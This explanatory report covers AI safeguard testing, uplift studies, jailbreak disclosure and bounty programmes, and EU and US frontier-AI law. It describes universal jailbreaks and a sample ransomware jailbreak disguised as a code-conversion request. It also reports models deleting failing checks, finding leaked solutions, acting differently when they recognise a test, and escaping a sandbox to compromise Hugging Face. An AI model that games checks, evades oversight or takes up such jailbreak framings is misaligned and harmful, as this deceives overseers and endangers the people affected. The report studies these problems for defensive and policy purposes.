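| 30 | About 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the tests, and the true rate may be far lower. But a company that wants to rule out rare failures needs thousands of tries, which is feasible for a program but not for a team of experts.

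Both calculations assume that the tries are independent and that testers draw their attacks from the same range as real attackers, but either assumption could be wrong. Testers often reword a few ideas. If 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10 per cent.

The 1 per cent can also arise in different ways. Every prompt might work once in 100 tries because the model chooses its words partly by chance, or one prompt in 100 might work every time and the rest never. In the second case, sending a single prompt 100 times gives only a 1 per cent chance of success, while sending 100 different prompts gives a 63 per cent chance, and the sender can then reuse or share the one that worked.

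Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are likely to be better than their first ones, which makes the calculation too optimistic. But account monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success. If the company closes an account after five suspicious requests and the person cannot return, that chance falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent.

### From a policy to evidence about safeguards

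In early 2025, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published a method for collecting this kind of evidence, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The principles draw on AISI's tests of several advanced models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on discussions with developers. They come with a template of questions for developers to answer. They cover safeguards against misuse but not protection against model theft.

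The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against whom and on what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan to assess them again at regular intervals.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. The coding company's terms may forbid customers from using its model for cyber attacks. Following AISI's advice, the company would restate this as a requirement that its safeguards prevent such use, so that a test could show if they fail. It would then name the attackers it has in mind, such as a criminal gang with some technical skill, and state its assumptions, such as that the gang has no help from an employee.

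In the second step, the company sorts its safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, keep someone who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all, for example by checking customers' identities or closing accounts. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change. The company can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.

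The evidence in the third step can come from red-teaming, testing the safeguards against existing collections of harmful requests, or automated attacks. AISI considers it important that outsiders gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. This position is closer to NIST's first draft on misuse than to its second.

Developers can test the safeguards separately or together, and the results may differ greatly. Suppose the coding company's model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and its filter also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of the requests will get through both. If the same wording confuses both, the figure will be 10 per cent, and the filter will have added nothing. Developers can find out which is closer to the truth only by testing the complete system.

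Safeguards need regular assessment because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. In the last step, the company explains why it believes its safeguards meet the requirement now and will continue to meet it. AISI suggests asking outsiders to criticize this explanation and perhaps publishing a version without the sensitive parts. AISI does not specify how strong the safeguards must be, so a company could set itself an easy requirement and complete all five steps with weak protection. If the company published the requirement, outsiders could at least object to it.

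AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI's researchers had wanted a similar argument in AI 800-1. The coding company would need evidence for each step of its safety case. Test results might support the claim that the gang would need weeks to get past the safeguards, but the company would need evidence about criminals to argue that a delay that long would put them off.

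Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported on 12 October that the institute had published technical guidance on testing gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their most advanced models. These gaps matter because a model can acquire skills late in training, after its developer has run the main tests.

### Designing an uplift study

Uplift studies measure how much a model would help a real person, which benchmarks and safeguard tests do not show. NIST is accepting comments on CAISSI's November 2026 draft about these studies, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027.

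Randomised controlled trials come from medicine, where researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts standards for such trials from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It organises its advice around four established kinds of validity and adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

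The coding company could use the four kinds to plan a study of whether its model helps inexperienced programmers break into an isolated test network.

| Kind of validity | What has to be true | How the study could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | The study is large enough, and the analysis suitable, to tell a real difference from chance | Too few people take part |
| Internal | The model caused the difference | People in the control group secretly use another chatbot |
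| Construct | The tasks and scores capture the ability of interest | The company asks people whether the model helped, instead of checking what they achieved |
| External | The result holds for other people, places and times | Students with two free afternoons stand in for a gang with six months |

The company would choose participants who resemble the attackers in its threat profile. If it worries about beginners, it should not recruit security professionals, who may need the model's help much less. It might also exclude people who have seen the tasks before, or divide them equally among the groups.

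What the study measures depends on its control group. If the group has only internet search, the study measures what the model adds to a search engine. If the group also has last year's public models, the study measures what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has, which is the marginal risk that NIST's second draft on misuse addresses. The second comparison will usually produce a smaller difference, so a company that wants its model to look harmless has a reason to prefer it and should explain its choice.

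Before the study starts, the company should choose an outcome it can check, such as the number of machines a participant gains control of in a week. If it records 20 outcomes and later reports only the most convenient one, the result will mean little.

Recruiting a large enough sample is often the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners would succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 62 people in each group. With 20 in each, it would miss the difference more than half the time. A small study may therefore find "no significant uplift" only because it had too few participants to detect it.

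Rare successes are even harder to study. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had worried about a model that turns one novice in 50 into a competent virologist. If 30 novices use such a model, there is only about a 45 per cent chance that at least one of them will become competent.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who carry out uplift studies and found problems at every stage of the work. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, which make studies by different teams comparable, and testing systems that track versions. Unlike in drug trials, a developer can update a model halfway through a study, so that the first and last participants use different products, and tracking versions helps with this.

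"Uplift" can refer to gains in productivity as well as to misuse, and the same study design can measure both. In March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would work with OpenMined, whose software lets organisations carry out evaluations without giving up control of their private data. The research would inform, among other things, voluntary practices for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

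### Models that cheat or recognise the test

All these methods assume that a model's behaviour in the test is a guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which may not be true. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes get high scores without solving the task. They may look up the benchmark's answers online, delete the checks that their code fails, or find a file of solutions left in the test environment. Evaluators can reduce such cheating by cutting off internet access where a task does not need it, isolating the environment and using another model to search the records of each run for signs of it.

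A model may also have seen the questions in training. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data it keeps secret, beginning with models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* linked the launch to growing official interest in independent testing and to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

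A model can detect that it is being tested even when the questions are secret, because a new question can still look like an exam question. NAAIMES links any resulting change in behaviour to cues in the input that real users' requests are unlikely to contain. The model might behave better in a safeguard test than it would with a customer, or do worse in a capability test than it could.

Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators look for such remarks, report them with the results and discuss how they affect the conclusions. Automated scanners can search many transcripts, but people should check a sample of the scanners' decisions.

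If the coding company runs 300 safeguard tests without a failure, but the model writes in 200 of them that it is probably being tested, only the other 100 provide much evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Even 3 per cent may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES acknowledges that there is no established way yet to measure this unspoken awareness.

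The best available precaution is to make tests resemble real use, which evaluators should try to do anyway. The coding company could base its tasks on the kinds of files and instructions its customers send, with their consent, rather than on neat puzzles. But this would make models harder to compare. Comparisons are easiest when every evaluator uses the same well-known tasks in the same format, and a model is most likely to recognise those tasks.

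### A proof about limits, and the case for monitoring

Requests from real customers are the only evidence that does not look like a test. On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports moving to a security model for AI systems based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Gödel published those theorems in 1931. The first applies to any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a mechanical procedure could list. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about numbers that nobody can prove from those axioms. Adding the statement as a new axiom does not complete the set, because the same method then produces another unprovable statement.

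By this logic, a developer who blocks a newly discovered attack has a new set of defences that another attack may also defeat. If so, it is a mistake in principle to test a model once and declare it secure, and the developer should expect to keep finding and repairing weaknesses for as long as people use the model. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues had already pointed to theoretical limits on common defences.

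Incompleteness arguments are about guarantees that cover every case. They do not show how many exceptions there are or how long an attacker would need to find one. Mathematicians have proved many theorems since Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and a developer can likewise gather good evidence that a safeguard stops most attacks of a particular kind. Gödel's work also gives no reason to prefer one model over another. The coding company still has to run the tests to learn whether its success rate is 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent.

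The practical case for monitoring holds even without the proof, because monitoring can test a model more thoroughly than most companies could before release. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a day to misuse the coding company's model and 1 per cent succeed. If staff review a random 1 per cent of all conversations, and recognise misuse when they see it, they have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing a successful attempt on the first day and a 99.9 per cent chance within a week.

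By the end of that week, however, about 700 attempts would have succeeded. A company can accept this for minor misuse that it can correct, but not for help with a weapon, where one success may be too many. For such dangers, it would still have to rely on tests before release and on restricting who can use the model.

A test result applies only to the version that the company tested. If the company repairs the flaw by retraining the model, its earlier 300 clean tries don't establish a bound of 1 per cent for the new version, and it needs another 300 to do so. A company that updates its model every week therefore needs safeguard tests that are practical to run every week, which means automated ones. It could then save its human experts for major changes and for attacks that automated tests are likely to miss.

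## Reports from outside researchers, 2023 to 2026

A developer that monitors its model will still miss some failures that outside researchers and users notice. The developer is more likely to fix these failures if those people know where to report them and feel safe doing so.

### The routine for software

Over about three decades, software companies have developed a routine for handling such reports, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. For example, a researcher who finds a security flaw in a web browser reports it privately to the company that makes the browser. The company acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and prepares a fix. The researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and can then publish them, which gives the company a reason to act quickly.

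The flaw also gets a CVE number, so that everyone who runs or repairs the software knows they are dealing with the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify all of them and arrange a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

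This routine fits models badly. In their paper on the FLARE-AI reporting form, Longpre and colleagues point out that a model has no clear line between working and broken, because its answers vary. Customers often cannot see when a company changes a model it runs online, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a finding a week later. Many harms are also not security bugs, so someone who finds, for example, that a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group may have no obvious place to report it.

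One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher may have to report it to each company, as with the hidden instruction in the retailer's assistant. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, are especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

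### Protection for people who test in good faith

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. They found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what testers do, such as trying to get past a model's refusals, and allowed the companies to close accounts or sue. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

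It is hard to tell how much research these rules prevented, because the evidence came from informal discussions among people who did test models and left out anyone too worried to start.

The 2024 proposal asked companies for two voluntary promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who tested a company's models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The second was a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended.

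In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for the agreed period. They would avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. If they came across confidential data, they would stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

A criminal who claimed to be a researcher would gain little from the legal safe harbour, because its protection would depend on what the person had done, including whether they had reported the flaw. The technical safe harbour is harder to operate, since a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user will do. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that did not want others to approve researchers could instead offer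 a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

Meta and Anthropic had already promised some protection for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. The 2024 paper objected to this because it left researchers who embarrassed a company dependent on that company's goodwill. The paper also acknowledged that a company can promise not to sue but cannot protect anyone from prosecution, for instance for generating sexual images of children while testing an image model.

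OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear exactly which activities these terms covered. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, now has a separate safe-harbour label for AI. Anthropic's older, now-closed disclosure programme on HackerOne had the general safe-harbour label but not the AI one.

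### A standard report

In 2024, organisers at DEF CON tested a fuller disclosure process than the one used in 2023. Participants received a description of what the model was for and what counted as a flaw, and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a body to coordinate reports across developers. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre describes flaw reporting at the time as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks on the social network X, some told only one company, and others kept quiet for fear of a ban or prosecution.

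In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build such a system. Its form begins with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The form directs anyone reporting such images to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in all.

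Suppose a researcher finds that the coding company's model, which normally refuses to write ransomware, will do so if she presents the request as converting an old program into another programming language. Her report might look like this, with the required fields first.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name and email address |
| System | The coding company's model, version 2.1, through its paid online interface |
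| Date and time | 3 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Type of flaw | Vulnerability: no known harm yet, but a criminal could use it |
| Description | The model writes ransomware when the user asks it to "convert" an old program |
| Likely impact | Financial loss and disruption for businesses |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact prompts and settings, in an attached file |
| How often it works | 12 of 40 attempts, compared with none of 40 when she asks directly |
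| Other systems affected | A rival's model, in 5 of 40 attempts |
| Rule broken | The company's ban on creating malware |
| Evidence | Session numbers, so that the company can find the conversations in its logs |
| Plans to publish | Not yet public; she plans to publish a summary after 90 days |

The company can use the success rate as a baseline for testing a repair. If it repeats the attack 40 times and it never succeeds, the rate has almost certainly fallen from 30 per cent, although it could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

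A company needs to know about a researcher's plans to publish, because a public jailbreak is more urgent. Yet of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT's and Google's had a field for whether the flaw was already public or soon would be. The forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's security bounty form to 53 in MITRE's, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. In consultations with 49 experts, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

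With FLARE-AI, a researcher could prepare one report for several developers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At launch, however, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations, which had agreed to receive them. Anthropic still asks people, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, to report a flaw that affects several companies' services to each company separately.

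### Bounties for jailbreaks

Some developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, a practice that signatories of the fourth White House commitment agreed to encourage. In 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to a bounty programme for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another in 2025, on filters that had not yet been released. This gave the company a chance to repair them before customers relied on them.

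By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Three of the two companies' programmes differ mainly in who can take part and what participants can publish.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who can take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
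| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safety challenge | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Ways past the model's safeguards against cyber attacks | None | Anyone | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants get free access to a version of its latest model with the current filters. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it, but little else. Anthropic decides by its own criteria whether an answer is detailed enough to earn a reward.

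OpenAI has changed the terms of its biology bounty several times. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got a model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry (OpenAI, 2025). By April 2026, there were five questions, and the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A second, different jailbreak might have earned only a smaller, discretionary award. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). A permanent programme is better suited to models that change every few months, because new weaknesses can appear at any time.

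In March, OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that it covers OpenAI's agents, such as the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. Excluding these leaves staff more time for harmful flaws, but OpenAI still has to judge which flaws are harmful.

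Much less is public about what participants have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a similar count in describing its biological bounty. Without knowing how many people tried, for how long and with what success, outsiders cannot tell whether an unclaimed reward means the safeguards are strong.

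Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave could find a way to report only a single bad answer there, not to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but an automated reply to such a serious report suggests that the address was not an adequate substitute for a disclosure programme.

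Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological weapons. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, which has a form the public can use for such reports (described in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*). But a form does not guarantee a reply or give the researcher any say in how the company rates the flaw's severity.

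### Agreeing how serious a jailbreak is

The US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then created its more open programme for cyber jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the industry's lack of a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

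The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4. Anthropic adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum severity level, and the company can assign a higher one. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, whatever its other scores.

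For example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rank as severe, but one that let a model find it today would score 0 because ordinary security scanners already detect it. Like other measures of marginal risk, the scale can hide a gradual rise in danger.

A common scale would make it harder for a developer to play down a finding, because others could check the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but want independent experts to hear appeals. They also want a similar standard for other dangers, including biological weapons, where a programme's own staff currently decide whether an answer is dangerous enough to earn a reward.

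### Passing reports between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that commented on NIST's draft guideline, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could help researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement with one company and are unsure whether they can report a flaw to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the information-sharing agreement more and to publish how often they do. Without those figures, a researcher who reports a flaw to one member cannot assume that the others will hear about it.

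AI companies have also taken a larger role in the CVE system, but mainly for flaws that their models find in other people's software. On 14 April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the system, said AI companies "should be better represented" in it, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had temporary authority to assign CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

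The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for a six-month trial. Participating AI companies must have people check each finding, provide reproducible evidence, and suggest a fix where possible. If the software's maker cannot assign CVE numbers, the AI company can assign one after 72 hours unless another authorised organisation has already done so. The pilot does not provide a CVE number for the ransomware jailbreak in the coding company's model, so the researcher and the two developers would still have no common identifier for it.

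### The case for limits

The companies' best reason for secrecy is that publishing a working jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm. That risk remains after one company fixes its model if the method still works on a competitor's. The software routine assumes that a fix will be ready within a few months, which may not be true for a model. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic capability of the model and take a long time to fix. A researcher who published after 90 days anyway might release an attack that still worked.

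Poor reports also take up staff time. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that slightly reworded versions of the same prompt could flood a reporting system. If staff take half an hour to check a report, and one in 20 describes a new flaw, they spend ten hours checking reports for each new flaw they find. AI makes this worse because it makes plausible reports easy to write. Privacy is another reason for limits, since a tester may come across other customers' data and include it in a report.

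Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme for a different reason. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both may be right, since a filter can stop known variants without fixing the underlying weakness. If so, Google would still benefit from receiving the examples.

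Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. An independent clearing house would check identities, grade reports, notify all the affected companies and publish how long they took to respond. It would also reduce duplicate work for the companies, but someone would have to pay for it and protect a dangerous collection of unfixed jailbreaks.

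These proposals answer most of the companies' concerns. The danger of a working jailbreak justifies withholding its prompts, but does not explain why a participant in Anthropic's biological bounty needs permission, even after Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak, to mention that it existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also fear reputational damage and lawsuits, since a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they do not show that any company ignored a report for this reason.

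### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed over whether a test of Anthropic's business systems, not its models, had followed the rules. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents had entered through third-party software. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its researchers reached meeting notes, salary details and staff messages about advanced models.

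Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details. They had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' parameters or the code of its AI systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off access the same day.

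Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

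The dispute was mainly about the conduct of Cathedral's staff, not the right to publish. Under its security bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly and asks them to coordinate the timing. These rules are far more permissive than its terms for biological jailbreaks. Under the duties in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, it would matter whether the outside software was open to testing, how much data the staff looked at after they knew they had gained access, and whether they reported all of it.

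Stamos's opinion helps establish that the weakness was real, but a researcher can find a real weakness and still break the rules. Both companies also had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic had its reputation to protect and Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government. An independent panel with access to the logs, like the one that settled disputes at DEF CON in 2024, would be better placed than either to decide whether Cathedral had acted in good faith.

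## Where voluntary guidance meets binding law, 2024 to 2026

No law requires developers to follow NIST's guidelines or run a bounty programme. But since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them by attacking them. California also regulates these developers, and New York will from January 2027. These laws leave most of the technical detail to the voluntary guidance.

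### The duty to test in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

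Under Article 55, the developer of such a model has to:

- evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes attacking the model and documenting the attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep records of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against intruders.

Article 55 does not specify how many attacks to run, who should run them or what result should stop a release. Its reference to standardised methods was also optimistic, since NIST, for example, did not publish even a draft on how to run benchmarks until January 2026.

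The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, and can require the developer to withdraw it from the market. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not Article 55.

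A gap in the duty to report incidents became visible after models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. Since the break-in damaged nothing physical, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. The Commission has acknowledged in its guidelines that the definition, which legislators wrote for AI systems, fits advanced models badly.

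### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it to give developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is much more specific than Article 55 of the Act.

A signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance which risks it will accept, and reports on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers. It must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people. Its testers must draw out the model's full abilities and measure how well the safeguards work, and they need enough time, expertise and access to do so. NIST and the UK's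 AI Security Institute give similar advice, but they cannot fine a company that ignores it.

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test for the four dangers, unless the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This requirement is firmer than NIST's second draft on misuse. However, few organisations have the expertise and permission to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so some signatories may be able to use the exception for a failed search.

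The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not it causes physical damage. An incident like the one in July fits this wording much better than it fits the Act's definition.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

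The Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code, and can take their commitments into account when setting fines. Meta, which did not sign, must still comply with Article 55, but has to show that it does in some other way and can expect more requests for information. Companies that declined to join the White House commitments of 2023 had no such legal duty.

### California's SB 53

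California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators had weakened SB 53 to reduce opposition. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year.

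SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If the 200-person coding company trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sold it in Europe, the EU would presume that it had to carry out adversarial testing, but SB 53 would require nothing from it. In findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might need more legislation.

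Large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The furniture retailer's refund problem would fall far below these thresholds. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which they used outside assessors.

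SB 53 does not require any particular test, so a developer could honestly describe a weak one and still comply. But the framework has to cover how the developer incorporates national standards, according to a summary by Plural, which tracks legislation. Developers therefore have to explain publicly how they use documents such as NIST's, even if they use them very little.

The law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. Suppose the coding company grew large enough for the law to apply, and promised in its framework that outside specialists would spend four weeks attacking each model before release. If it released a model after two weeks of testing, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Without SB 53, it would mainly risk criticism. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, the state would find it much harder to prove a violation. The company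 could also shorten the four weeks to two, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in SB 53's second month, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying that the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous and that its safety report on the model had clarified it. State officials would not tell Fortune whether they were investigating. A developer has an advantage in such a dispute if it can write an unclear rule and later explain what it meant.

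California's AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this did not apply to the July break-in, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The article is probably right that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, but the law is slightly broader than it describes. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, even if no one is injured, if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion is for tests designed to provoke such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

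Even a reportable incident might not become public quickly, because developers report it to the state and not to the people affected. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the duties in New York's RAISE Act were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

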